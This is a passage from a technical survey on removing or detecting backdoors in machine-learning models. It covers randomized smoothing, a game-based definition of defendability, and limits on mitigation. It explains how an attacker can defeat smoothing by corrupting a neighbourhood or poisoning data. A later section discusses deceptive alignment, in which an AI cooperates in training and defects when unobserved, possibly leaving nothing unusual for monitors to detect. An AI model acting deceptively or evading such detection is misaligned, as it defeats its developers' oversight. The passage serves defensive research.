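The defender can often reduce this number. The security argument allows her to replace the second and third steps with any procedure that computes her output from only the list and the trusted samples. If the list shows that the target depends on six bits, she can record the label for each of their 64 combinations. If the labels are exact, she needs about 1,150 random samples to cover all 64 combinations, with a one-in-a-million chance of missing any.

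Eve's original model is 90% accurate, and its 10% error rate is too high for any of these conditions. No coefficient of a yes-or-no function can exceed 1, so the theorem never allows an error rate above 1/144, or 0.7%. Even the weaker condition allows at most 1/12, or 8.3%.

Like the earlier mitigators, this one requires uniformly distributed inputs, so the bits are independent here. Entries on a tax return depend on each other. For example, someone who reports a spouse's income has almost certainly also ticked the box for being married. Servedio notes that many learning results for uniform inputs extend to bits that are independent but biased towards one value. Such an extension might help with answers that are usually "no", but it would not cover dependent bits.

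## Smooth functions and averaging over nearby inputs

The mitigators described so far need a target function with a rigid mathematical form. Many real rules have no known form of that kind but do have the weaker property that a small change to the input rarely changes the right answer. Writing "St." instead of "Street" doesn't make a fraudulent return honest. If Eve's model changes its answer because of such a small edit, a defender might recover the right answer by querying the model at many inputs close to the suspicious one.

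### Randomized smoothing

The standard method of this kind is *randomized smoothing*, which researchers developed as a defence against adversarial examples. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input x and runs the supplied model f on the result. She repeats this many times and returns the most common label. This procedure defines a new model, g. As Alam and Saalmann point out, g is identical to f when σ is zero and becomes a constant function as σ grows without limit.

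Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how far x can move before g's label might change. Suppose the labels are yes or no, and f gives the commoner label to a fraction p of the noisy copies of x. Then g gives that label to every input within a distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the *certified radius* R is about 0.64. At p = 0.99 it is 1.16, and at p = 0.5 it is zero. With more than two labels, the radius is half of σ times the difference between Φ⁻¹ for the commonest label and Φ⁻¹ for the runner-up.

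The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and moving x by δ shifts the whole cloud by δ. The formula comes from the worst case, in which f gives the more common label to everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the shift carries part of the cloud across. That label's share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), which stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Since f could be this function, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

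The theorem holds for any f, including Eve's model. But the defender can only estimate p, which limits the radius she can certify. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, she can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9931. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 1.23. Using 100,000 copies would raise it only to 1.91.

More noise allows a larger radius but destroys information the model uses. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labeled 67% of images correctly, and for 49% of images the label was both correct and provably constant within a distance of 0.5. With σ = 1, it labeled 44% correctly, and for 12% the label was both correct and provably constant within a distance of 3. A distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to shift 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness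 levels out of 255.

### What a certificate is worth

A certified radius shows only that g's label is constant near x, not that the label is right, but this is still useful against doctored returns. Suppose the smoothed model passes a return with a certified radius of 0.64. Any original version within that distance would also have passed, so doctoring on that scale gained the filer nothing. The IRS can conclude this without seeing the original or knowing whether the return was doctored.

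Smoothing can provide such certificates despite the undetectability theorems because it replaces the supplied model and certifies the replacement. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues explain that an honest model might have no weak spots while an indistinguishable backdoored model has one next to every input, so no efficient test of the supplied model can distinguish the two cases.

### The 2022 defence

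Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues included a version of smoothing alongside their negative results. Their models output a score between −1 and 1, and the defender takes an average instead of a vote:

g(x) = average of f(x + t), where t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

Switching from yes-or-no labels to scores allows a guarantee at every input, without any assumption about the supplied model, because a score can change gradually. With labels, some inputs have to lie next to the boundary between the two labels, so no method can protect every input.

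The assumptions concern the target function and the inputs. The target must be *L-Lipschitz*, which means that its value changes by at most L per unit of distance. Real inputs must be uniformly distributed over a set of finite volume. For inputs with d coordinates, the theorem then promises that

- |g(x) − g(y)| is at most (e√2/σ)·|x − y| for any two inputs x and y, and
- the average error of g is at most that of f plus 2Lσ√d.

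Under the first guarantee, an attacker gains little from changing the input by much less than σ. The constant e√2 is about 3.8, and an exact calculation lowers it to about 0.8. The second guarantee reflects how far the noisy copies are from x. They typically lie about σ√d away, where the target's value may differ from its value at x by as much as Lσ√d. The number of queries doesn't depend on d. By the paper's bound, about 2,900 queries are enough to compute g(x) to within 0.1 with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and about 290,000 are enough to compute it to within 0.01 with the same chance of failure.

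In high dimensions, the second guarantee requires a very smooth target. With 100 coordinates, each between 0 and 10, and σ = 0.5, the bound on the added error is 10L, so keeping the bound to 0.1 requires L to be at most 0.01. Opposite corners of this cube are 100 apart, so the target could vary by at most 1 over the cube, which is half the range that scores can cover.

In the paper's example, L = d^(−3/4), the supplied model has average error ε, and σ = ε·d^(1/4). The average error of g is then at most 3ε, and moving its score by more than ¼ requires changing the input by at least ε·d^(1/4)/(4√2·e). If the inputs consist of zeros and ones, the attacker must flip a number of bits that grows as √d. But with a million bits and ε = 0.1, the protected distance is only 0.21, or 0.99 with the exact constant. Flipping a single bit is a change of size 1, so the guarantee does not cover even one flipped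 bit.

The proof also requires the target to fade to zero at the edge of the set of real inputs, a condition missing from the theorem. This is because the proof sets the target to zero outside that set and then applies the Lipschitz condition across the edge. In the cube above, only about 1.7% of the noisy copies of a random real input stay inside. If the target is 1 everywhere in the cube, L is zero, so the theorem's bound on the added error is zero. But with the model set to zero outside the cube, as in the proof, a perfect model would get an average score of about 0.017 instead of 1. If the defender used the model's actual outputs outside the cube, she would be relying on values that nobody had checked and that Eve could choose.

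The first guarantee needs no assumptions about the target or the inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that a defender can therefore smooth any model and then use trusted samples to check whether the smoothed model is still accurate.

The defender also has to guess how large a change Eve, the attacker, will make. If Eve knows σ, she can plan for larger changes, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues say their black-box backdoor can be adapted to survive the noise. They rely on other safeguards to detect changes that large. Their Fourier backdoor doesn't need adapting, because its key flips the model's answer at almost every input, including the noisy copies. The vote at a doctored input is therefore the opposite of the vote at the original, whatever σ is.

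### Corrupting a whole neighbourhood

Eve can also target one particular input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues conclude that smoothing is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors, because it works only if the model is right at most points near the input, and an attacker can make it wrong at all of them.

Suppose a favoured client's return, x*, lies in the middle of the 100-dimensional cube, and Eve's model is wrong at every point within a distance of 6. With σ = 0.5, about 99.7% of the noisy copies of x* fall in this region, so the vote gives Eve's label. The region takes up less than one part in 10⁶¹ of the cube, so no accuracy test will detect it. With a 99.7% share, the defender would even get a certificate that the smoothed model gives the same label everywhere within about 1.4 of x*, though that label is wrong.

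This works so well because there are many dimensions. In a square with sides of length 10, a disc that contains 86% of the noisy copies covers about 3% of the area, so a few hundred trusted samples would probably reveal it.

The corrupted region is consistent with the 2022 theorem. The smoothed score still changes gradually and its average error is still low, but neither guarantee ensures accuracy at x* in particular. Smoothing therefore fails the definition of secure mitigation, because Eve can change the answer at x* by choosing whether to include the corrupted region in the model she supplies. In the IRS example, smoothing may stop small secret alterations to returns, but it doesn't protect against secret lists of people. Eve also doesn't have to build the model herself. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Schneider and others in which poisoned training data was enough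 to defeat smoothing.

The weakness is that the defender's queries are distributed differently from real inputs. At the centre of the cloud of queries, an input is about 10⁹⁰ times as likely to be a query as a real input. The earlier mitigators avoid this by drawing each query from the population distribution, but this requires the defender to know that distribution and the target to have enough structure that its values at distant inputs determine its value at x*.

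Smoothness doesn't provide that structure. One possible target in the same cube is zero everywhere. Another is zero except within a distance of 5 from x*, where it rises steadily to 1 at x*. Both are smooth, with slopes of at most 0.2. They differ by 1 at x* but agree on all but one part in 10⁶⁹ of the cube. A model that always outputs zero fits both almost perfectly, as with the two polynomials on the unit ball, and no realistic number of trusted samples would show which target is the true one. So a defender who knows only that the target is this smooth can't recover its value at x* by any method.

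### Smoothing the training process

Most later work has used smoothing against a different attacker, who tampers with the training data. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, generalized the method to backdoors and found it feasible in theory but of limited effect. *RAB* (2020) describes a procedure that makes many noisy copies of the training set, trains a classifier on each and combines their predictions. This extends the earlier method by adding noise to the training data as well as the input.

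Two papers from 2026 extend these guarantees. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* defines a prediction as robust if it stays the same whenever the training set and the test input each change by no more than a fixed amount. The paper uses tools from differential privacy to combine the effects of random training and random noise at test time into one certificate. Earlier methods could combine them exactly only in simple cases, such as Gaussian noise at both stages.

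Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train each classifier on a small random sample of the data, with noise added. If m of n training examples are poisoned, a sample of k contains only about km/n of them, and much less noise is enough to mask their effect. In one test on handwritten 1s and 7s, the attacker may alter both training and test images by a distance of up to 1. With 2% of the training images altered, the method still proves its answer correct for over 45% of test images, whereas RAB's certificates are useless once the share passes 0.5%. But 45% is low for a task with two labels, because a classifier that called every image a 1 would be right about half the time and no attack could change its answers.

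Neither paper helps the IRS, because the defender has to run the training. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for their experiments on handwritten digits and 1,000 for those on small photographs.

*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) comes closer to the case of a supplied model, because it randomizes a language model's parameters as well as the test text. Its guarantee compares the smoothed model with one trained on clean data, and holds only if the attacker's changes stay within a certified radius. If Eve built the model from scratch, there may be no clean version to measure those changes from. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that early smoothing certificates for small image patches had limited practical coverage for complex backdoors.

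### Combining local and global methods

Smoothing and the Fourier mitigator suit very different targets. The Fourier mitigator easily handles the parity of 50 bits, but smoothing is poorly suited to it because flipping any one bit changes the label. If the noise flips each bit with probability 10%, a noisy copy has the same parity as the original only 50.0007% of the time. Smoothing is better suited to the majority of 101 bits. This function is far from heavy, but under the same noise the correct label is always the most common among noisy copies, so smoothing preserves the function. Eve could still corrupt the neighbourhood of an input she cared about.

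Alam and Saalmann list whether the two approaches can be combined as one of their open questions. One straightforward way is to mitigate first and then smooth the clean model. Applying the same procedure to two distributions can't increase the total variation distance between them, so if the mitigated model is nearly canonical, the smoothed version is too. The defender then gets a model that Eve has not influenced and that resists small changes to the input, which the clean model might not.

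This still requires a target with the right global structure. If the target is only smooth, the example of the two targets in the cube shows that no method can recover the true value at every input. A combined method would have to aim for a canonical answer that Eve can't influence, even if that answer is sometimes wrong.

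## Function classes of bounded complexity

Smoothness is too weak an assumption to protect an input that Eve picks. Christiano and colleagues instead consider a setting where the input under attack is chosen at random. There, it is enough for the defender to know that the target belongs to a class with a low VC dimension, meaning one that can't label any large set of inputs in every possible way.

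### The game

The setting is a game with n-bit inputs and yes-or-no labels. As before, f is the supplied model. The original function, h, is the target function, and h* is Eve's altered version of h.

1. Eve, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and a function h from an agreed class.
2. A random draw from D produces the trigger, x*.
3. Eve chooses h* from the same class. It must differ from h at x*, and on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
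4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives, which is either h with a fresh random input or h* with x*.

The defender then accepts or rejects the input. She wins if she accepts in the first case or rejects in the second, and she can't lose the second case if Eve's h* breaks the rules. She has the full description of the function she received and can run it on more inputs from D, but she doesn't get the true labels. Random guessing wins half the time. The class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

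The 2022 theorems don't rule out success here. With two labels, winning the game amounts to correcting the model at one input. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is all a defender needs if the attacker can modify the model only once, because judging inputs at run time is like modifying the model after the attacker has finished.

### Why the trigger has to be random

Suppose the class consists of all functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. With 20-bit inputs, the class contains 1,048,576 functions but has a VC dimension of only 1. Suppose also that all inputs are equally likely and that Eve sees the trigger before she chooses h.

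The attacker can then choose h to be the function that equals 1 only at x*, and h* to be a function that equals 1 only at a random input. The two disagree on only two inputs in about a million. In both the honest and the backdoored case, the defender gets a function with its 1 at a random place, together with an unrelated random input. (Christiano and colleagues add a small adjustment for when the random place happens to be x*, which makes the two cases exactly alike.) No method can tell the cases apart better than chance here, even though this is about the simplest class there is.

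Eve has removed a backdoor that was already in h. The order of moves in the game prevents this, because she must choose h first, and its 1 will almost certainly be somewhere other than x*. Then the only function in the class that changes the answer at x* is the one whose 1 is at x*, so a defender who rejects whenever the model outputs 1 will nearly always win.

### Learning from the suspect model

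The main theorem allows the defender unlimited computing time. For a class of VC dimension d, some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no method can guarantee more than the larger of 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 and 1/2, which coin tossing achieves. So, up to a constant factor, the defender succeeds exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d.

She learns the function again from the suspect model's answers, using a learner that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth described in 1994. Given m − 1 random labelled examples, this learner predicts the label of a new random input with an error rate of at most d/m.

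Take d = 10 and ε = 0.0001. The defender draws 2,000 inputs from D, labels them with the supplied model and has the learner predict the label of the input she is judging. She repeats this, say, 2,000 times with fresh inputs. If more than half of the predictions differ from the model's answer, she rejects the input.

If the model is honest, all the labels come from h, and the learner is wrong about a random input at most 0.5% of the time. The share of wrong predictions for each input therefore averages at most 0.5% across inputs, and it can exceed one half for at most 1% of them.

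If the model is Eve's, a prediction can go wrong in two ways:

- **The sample contains an altered input.** The chance of this is at most 2,000 × 0.0001 = 20%. The samples are independent, so the chance that a quarter or more of them are spoiled is below 1 in 20,000.
- **The learner errs even though it has h's labels.** This again happens at most 0.5% of the time on average, so it affects a quarter or more of the predictions for at most 2% of triggers.

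The majority can be wrong only if at least one of these spoils a quarter of the predictions, so the defender misses at most about 2% of triggers. The coin toss makes the two cases equally likely, so her overall failure rate is at most about 1.5%.

The samples have to be fairly small. With 100,000 inputs per sample, the learner's error rate would fall to 0.01%, but a typical sample would contain about ten altered inputs, and a good learner would learn Eve's alteration too. With 2,000 inputs per sample, four samples in five contain no altered inputs.

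This argument also depends on the trigger being random. If a sample contains no altered inputs, its labels are exactly those that h would have given. Eve fixed h before x* was drawn, so x* is another random input to the learner, and the learner's average error rate applies to it. If Eve could choose x*, she would choose an input that the learner usually gets wrong.

### Where the limit comes from

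The upper bound on the defender's success comes from inputs whose labels are unrelated. For d = 10, the class can label some set of ten inputs in every possible way. Eve gives nine of them a probability of 0.0001 each and the tenth the remaining 99.91%. She labels the nine at random and flips the label of the trigger if it is one of them. The result is still a random labelling in the class, so the defender can only guess on those nine inputs and must fail at least 0.045% of the time. The method above comes within a factor of about 33 of this failure rate.

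The same construction defeats the defender when ε is large. If ε is 0.1, the error rate of the model that Eve sold to the IRS, a VC dimension of 11 is enough to keep the defender from doing better than chance. For neural networks, the VC dimension grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Against a class of networks with a million weights, Eve could in the worst case defeat the defender by altering about one input in a million. Worst cases may be a poor guide, since networks often learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests, and a defence based on learning would benefit from this too. Kaneko similarly calls a related bound loose for language models of current size.

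The game assumes that ε is small, but a buyer would need some way to know this. To confirm with 95% confidence that Eve's model is wrong on at most one return in 10,000, the IRS would need about 30,000 audited returns on which the model made no errors. If it instead trained the 1994 learner directly on those 30,000 trusted labels, the error rate would be at most about 0.03%, compared with a failure rate of up to 1.5% for the method that relies on Eve. The ratio between these bounds is about 45 to 1 for any d and ε. The theorem therefore helps only a defender who has some other reason to believe that ε is small, since one who has to check it herself would do better to ignore Eve's model and train on the trusted labels.

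### Squinting at the model

Christiano and colleagues also give a second method, which involves no learning from samples. The defender doesn't trust f at any particular input but knows that it is close to h overall. So she looks at the functions in its neighbourhood, picks one at random, and checks whether that function agrees with f on the input in question. The chance of picking a function q is proportional to

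P(q)·e^(−m·|q − f|),

where |q − f| is the fraction of inputs on which q and f disagree, P is a set of starting weights for the functions in the class, and m controls how closely the choice concentrates around f.

If Eve replaces h with a function h* that differs from h on a fraction ε of inputs, the defender becomes at most e^(2mε) times as likely to pick any given function. For m = 2,000 and ε = 0.0001, this factor is about 1.5. The defender's answer at any input, including x*, is therefore nearly as reliable as if she had started from h. Differential privacy relies on the same kind of factor, and the idea is close to the canonical models of Goldwasser and colleagues.

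With suitable starting weights, the failure rate is at most of order dε·log(1/(dε)), slightly worse than for learning and voting. The advantage is that the defender can measure how well the functions she picks agree with f on random inputs. If they agree well, the method is reliable in that case, even where the general theorem gives only a weak guarantee.

### Defences that run in reasonable time

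The 1994 learner takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if a method that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ wins with confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below some inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ.

One way to get there is to use a faster learner. A class is *efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable* if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples, under any distribution, and find a rule that is very probably almost right. Every such class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can replace the 1994 learner with this algorithm and take a vote as before. For 99% confidence, she learns 922 rules in the proof. Each has an error rate of at most 1 in 1,200, except for a 1 in 1,200 chance that learning it fails. She could also store the rules and use their vote on later inputs, which would give her a complete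 replacement model.

The converse is false, because a class can be defendable without being learnable. Christiano and colleagues first give a class of 2ⁿ functions that behave like separate tables of random bits. No fast algorithm can learn a typical function in this class. But any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so Eve has no permissible h* to choose, and a defender who accepts everything wins. Because this example is somewhat trivial, they add a second class in which every function may have one hard-coded exception. Eve can now always change the answer at x*, but the defender can read the function's description and reject the input if it is the exception.

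The proof gives all programs access to a shared random function, which doesn't exist in ordinary computing. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that, if one-way functions exist, some class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable even without this shared function. They had no natural example, but they suggest Boolean formulas, which are built from "and", "or" and "not", as a candidate. No efficient algorithm can learn these formulas if computing discrete cube roots, a problem in number theory, is hard.

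Some classes are too rich for any efficient defence. Under cryptographic assumptions, these include the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Kaneko describes the game as the closest work to the theory of poisoned labels, and points out that this obstacle disappears if Eve can influence the model only through the labels of training examples, because she then cannot choose h* directly.

To learn the trigger rule in that case, a defender needs examples of triggers. Kaneko tested whether the defender could get them from the backdoored model. The trigger was the presence of k particular strings in a text. Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and labelled them by the model's behaviour. For k up to 2, the defender needed no more examples than with true labels. For k from 3 to 8, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and at k = 10 most runs failed even with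 10,000 examples.

### Decision trees

Decision trees allow a much faster defence that involves no learning. A leaf is where the tree stops and outputs a label, and its *depth* is the number of different bits that the tree reads on the way there. Christiano and colleagues assume that all inputs are equally likely, so a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. The defender rejects any input whose leaf is too deep.

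Suppose trees in the class have at most 100 leaves and the defender wants 99% confidence. The theorem then sets the threshold at depth 14 and requires ε to be below 10⁻⁸. A leaf at depth 14 or more receives at most one input in 16,384, so all such leaves together receive at most 0.6% of inputs. A random input to an honest tree is therefore rarely rejected.

The trigger x* reaches a leaf in h and a leaf in h* that have different labels. Any input that matches x* on the bits tested along the two paths reaches the same two leaves, so h and h* disagree on it as well. If the leaves are at depths k and k*, at least a fraction 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs match x* on those bits. Eve may alter fewer than one input in 10⁸, so k + k* has to be at least 27. For 99.4% of possible triggers, the leaf in h is at depth 13 or less, so the leaf in h* must be at depth 14 or more, and the defender rejects the trigger.

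Eve can't avoid this by rearranging her tree, because the argument covers every tree in the class that computes a permissible h*. The check evaluates the tree once and uses no other data. A defender could also use the Fourier methods for learning trees from queries, since she can answer the queries herself, but those methods need at least about n queries.

The promise about ε is even harder to verify here, because confirming an error rate below 10⁻⁸ would take about 300 million audits. The proof also requires uniform inputs, or at least independent bits. If the bits depended on each other, a common kind of input might follow a long path. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that are constant over large regions, perhaps without uniform inputs.

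### Mechanistic defences

The depth check examines how the model arrived at its answer, without running the model on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call a defence of this kind *mechanistic*. In a decision tree, an exception for a rare input needs a long path, which is easy to see, but the exception may be better hidden in other kinds of program.

An obvious approach for Boolean formulas would be to look at each gate (each "and" or "or") and check whether the values it receives would be unusual for a random input. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. For four bits, the original function is "x₃ and x₄", and the altered version is

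((x₁ or x₄x₂)x₂ or x₄x₃)x₃,

where two expressions side by side mean "and". Multiplying this out gives "x₁x₂x₃ or x₃x₄", which differs from the original only when the first three bits are 1 and the last is 0.

The same pattern works for any number of bits. With 100 bits, the two functions disagree on only one input out of 2¹⁰⁰, yet every gate in the nested formula receives each combination of values at least one time in eight, so no single gate looks unusual on the trigger input. But in the multiplied-out version, one part is true only when the first 99 bits are all 1, which almost never happens. A mechanistic defence might therefore have to rewrite the formula before inspecting it, and no general method for doing so is known.

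Researchers have tried looser versions of the idea on neural networks, under the name *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Erik, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, says the aim is to flag outputs that an AI produces for "unusual reasons", without requiring a person to understand those reasons. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports on many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated anomalous inputs from ordinary ones very well on some tasks, but not on all of them. The anomalies that Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) try to flag in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* include backdoor triggers. None of these methods comes with a guarantee like the one for decision trees.

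### Two sets of assumptions

The game appeared at about the same time as the 2024 paper on mitigation, and the two make nearly opposite assumptions.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked input | Random | Eve's choice |
| Population | Eve's choice | Set by nature, within a family the defender specifies |
| True labels | Follow a function in the class exactly | May depart from the rule |
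| Access to the supplied model | Full description | Queries only |
| Trusted samples | None | Some methods use them |
| Goal | The original function's label | A canonical label that is accurate on average |

Because Eve chooses the population, learning and voting has to work for every distribution. The defender therefore doesn't need to know what real inputs look like, as long as she can draw them. The method would work even on tax returns with categories and entries that depend on each other, which the linear and Fourier methods can't handle. The IRS could use unaudited returns, though the worked example above would take four million of them.

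The random trigger is a much larger concession on Eve's side. The 2% bound on missed triggers is an average over the population, so the vote might fail every time for one particular 2% of returns. If Eve can work out which returns those are, she can look for clients among the people who file them. The theorem offers no protection against returns with doctored addresses, because they are so rare that they barely affect the average.

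The proof never uses the requirement that h give exactly the right labels. So h could instead be the model with 90% accuracy that an honest Eve would have delivered, provided that it belongs to a class with a low VC dimension. Then ε would count only her deliberate changes, which might be very few. But only Eve would know h, so no number of audits could measure ε, and the defender would recover the honest model's answer even where it is wrong.

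Christiano and colleagues suggest a version for numerical labels in which h* must be close to h in average squared difference but differ from it by at least 1 at the trigger. They prove nothing about this version. The mitigators for linear and polynomial rules already handle numerical labels, at inputs that Eve chooses, but only because those targets have much more structure.

### The analogy with deceptive alignment

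Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) designed the game with *deceptive alignment* in mind more than dishonest suppliers. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to stop cooperating when those signs are missing. Hilton, one of the four, explains in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (2024) that current training methods are good at improving average behaviour but give no real guarantee about the worst case.

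In the analogy, D is the distribution of training inputs, h is a fully cooperative model, h* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input on which h* stops cooperating. A developer can monitor a model while it runs, so judging one input at a time is a reasonable goal. The promise about ε is easier to accept than it was for the IRS, because training would tend to correct the deceptive model if it misbehaved often on training inputs.

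Christiano and colleagues admit that the analogy with deceptive models fails in one respect, because the trigger in the game is random. The occasion for a deceptive model's defection depends on the model's architecture and training, and perhaps on careful reasoning about whether anyone is watching. Learning and voting may succeed in the game only because fresh samples are likely to miss a random trigger. This method also trains new models, and the original worry was that ordinary training produces deceptive ones. Christiano and colleagues see somewhat more promise in the second method, which picks from functions near the supplied one.

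They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences. If a model behaves differently because it has inferred that it is no longer in training, a detector might flag the part of the computation that made this inference, since that part would be inactive on most inputs. But a model that always does whatever best serves its long-term aims might use the same computation to cooperate and to defect, and then nothing unusual would happen inside it when it defected.

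A trained network may also be hard to read because training doesn't produce tidy programs. The developer can observe the whole training process and the data, an advantage that the game leaves out. Christiano and colleagues propose variants of the game in which the defender gets some information about how the function came about.

ARC has since concentrated on the mechanistic approach. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, now back as its executive director, sets out a plan to find mechanistic explanations for why a network behaves as it does in training, and to use them to predict when that behaviour will change. He thinks such explanations very likely exist in principle, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

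## Limits on removal and how it compares with detection

Every removal method described so far relies on some known structure in the target function. Several theorems rule out a general method that could clean any model, whatever the target function, with less work than retraining.

### Targets without a pattern

Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) consider a target function h chosen at random, so that each n-bit input's label is an independent coin flip. Suppose Eve is honest and supplies h itself. The mitigator draws k trusted samples and makes q queries, where k and q are each at most 2ⁿ/4.

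Knowing the labels of other inputs doesn't help predict the label of a new one, so the mitigator can do no better than keep a lookup table. It stores the labels of the inputs it has sampled or queried, at most k + q of them, and guesses the rest. A learner without Eve's model can fill a table of the same size from trusted samples. Some samples will be repeats, but until the table covers half of all inputs, each draw is more likely than not to be new, so the learner needs at most about 2(k + q) samples on average. With 20-bit inputs, a table of 100,000 entries gives an accuracy of about 55%, and filling it takes about 105,000 samples.

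This comparison counts a query and a trusted sample equally, although for the IRS only the sample requires an audit. The proof also uses only the accuracy half of the definition of secure mitigation. When Eve is honest, a mitigator that returned her model unchanged would be perfectly accurate without any audits.

Adding the security requirement closes this gap. Eve could replace the label of any input x* with a fresh coin flip before handing over the model. Unless x* is among the trusted samples, nothing available to the mitigator would then depend on h(x*), so it would get x* right half the time. A secure mitigator has to behave almost identically whether or not Eve made this change, so it also gets x* right only about half the time when she leaves the model alone. This holds for every input outside the trusted samples, so the mitigator is practically no more accurate than a table filled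 from trusted samples alone, however many queries it makes. For 90% accuracy on 20-bit inputs, it would need about 1.7 million trusted samples, which is more than the number of possible inputs.

Tax fraud is unlikely to be this random. But the argument shows that a mitigator needs some connection between the labels of different inputs, and Eve's model can't provide one if the target has none.

### Arbitrary input distributions

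Structure in the target may still not be enough if the defender knows nothing about how the inputs are distributed. The theorem behind this, from *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* (Feldman, 2009), is about *agnostic* learning, not backdoors. In agnostic learning, the labels need not follow any rule in a given class, and the learner only has to do almost as well as the best rule in it. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie conjectured in 1994 that queries never help with this.

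Feldman proved them right for learners that have to work under every input distribution. Suppose an algorithm A uses queries and succeeds under all distributions. A learner without queries can run it as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled samples. The number needed is of order (d·log(d/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε², where ε is the tolerated excess error, δ is the chance of failure, and d is the VC dimension of the rules that A may output together with those it competes against.
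2. Treat the batch as the whole population, so that every input outside it has probability zero.
3. Run A on this small population. If A queries an input in the batch, answer with its label. If A queries any other input, make up an answer.

The made-up answers don't affect which rule fits best, because their inputs have probability zero. A works under every distribution, including this one. The batch is large enough that a rule that does well on it almost certainly does well on the real population. (If an input appears in the batch with both labels, Feldman deletes one example of each, since every rule gets exactly one of the two right.) Apart from the time to draw the batch, the learner takes about as long as A.

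To apply this to mitigation, Goldwasser and colleagues again suppose that Eve is honest. Her model then returns the true label for every query, so a mitigator that works under every distribution is a learner with queries. The simulation can therefore replace Eve. They conclude that mitigation can't in general be faster than learning from scratch.

The simulation works for global mitigators, which output a finished rule. A local mitigator queries Eve's model for each new input, and in the simulation it would get a made-up answer. To handle this case, a learner could collect 1/ε₀ trusted samples, add the new input x* with a made-up label, and present this list to the mitigator as if it were Eve's model of a very small population. At most one label on the list is wrong, so the loss is at most ε₀, and a secure mitigator must answer at x* almost as it would if that label were right. Since x* comes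 from the same distribution as the rest of the list, the answer is about as accurate as the mitigator's guarantee promises. If the mitigator uses trusted samples of its own, the list must be much longer than the number it uses, so that it rarely needs the true label of x*. The learner therefore doesn't need Eve, and uses roughly as many audits as the IRS would need just to check her model's loss.

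None of this applies to mitigators built for one known distribution. The simulation might give such a mitigator a population of only 100,000 of the 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs. This is far from the uniform distribution the mitigator requires, so its guarantee would not hold. Under uniform inputs, queries do seem to help, as they do in learning parities from noisy labels.

Feldman showed that queries give a similar advantage if one-way functions exist, which is a possibly weaker assumption. The proof uses a *pseudorandom function*, which is easy to compute with a secret key but looks random to any efficient observer without it. In a simplified version of the construction, each input has two parts, z and x. The label is the parity of a secret set of bits of x, and a pseudorandom function of z determines whether that parity is flipped. Random samples almost never share the same z, so their labels look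 like coin flips. A learner with queries can hold z fixed, vary x, and find the secret set with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm.

Knowing that set isn't enough to predict the labels, because the learner also needs the key to the pseudorandom function. Earlier constructions hid such information in a small region of the input space. In agnostic learning, every label in that region could be wrong with almost no effect on overall accuracy, and Eve could corrupt a model in the same way. Feldman instead divides the space into many equal blocks and hides the keys to all the earlier blocks in each one. The learner finds the last block that is still readable and uses it to predict the labels in every block before it. She guesses on that block and the ones after it. Guessing loses her little accuracy, because even the best rule in the class does barely better than chance on the later blocks, and the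 readable block is only a small part of the space.

### Models that hide how they work

These results limit a defender who can only query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a defender could still hope to mitigate faster by reading the model's full description. Christiano and colleagues show that in their game, where the defender judges one random trigger, having the full description isn't enough in general. The class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and efficient *indistinguishability obfuscators* exist. These circuits are networks of simple logic gates that can carry out any efficient computation. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites circuits so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits that compute the same function. Jain, Lin and Sahai have constructed one from well-studied hardness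 assumptions.

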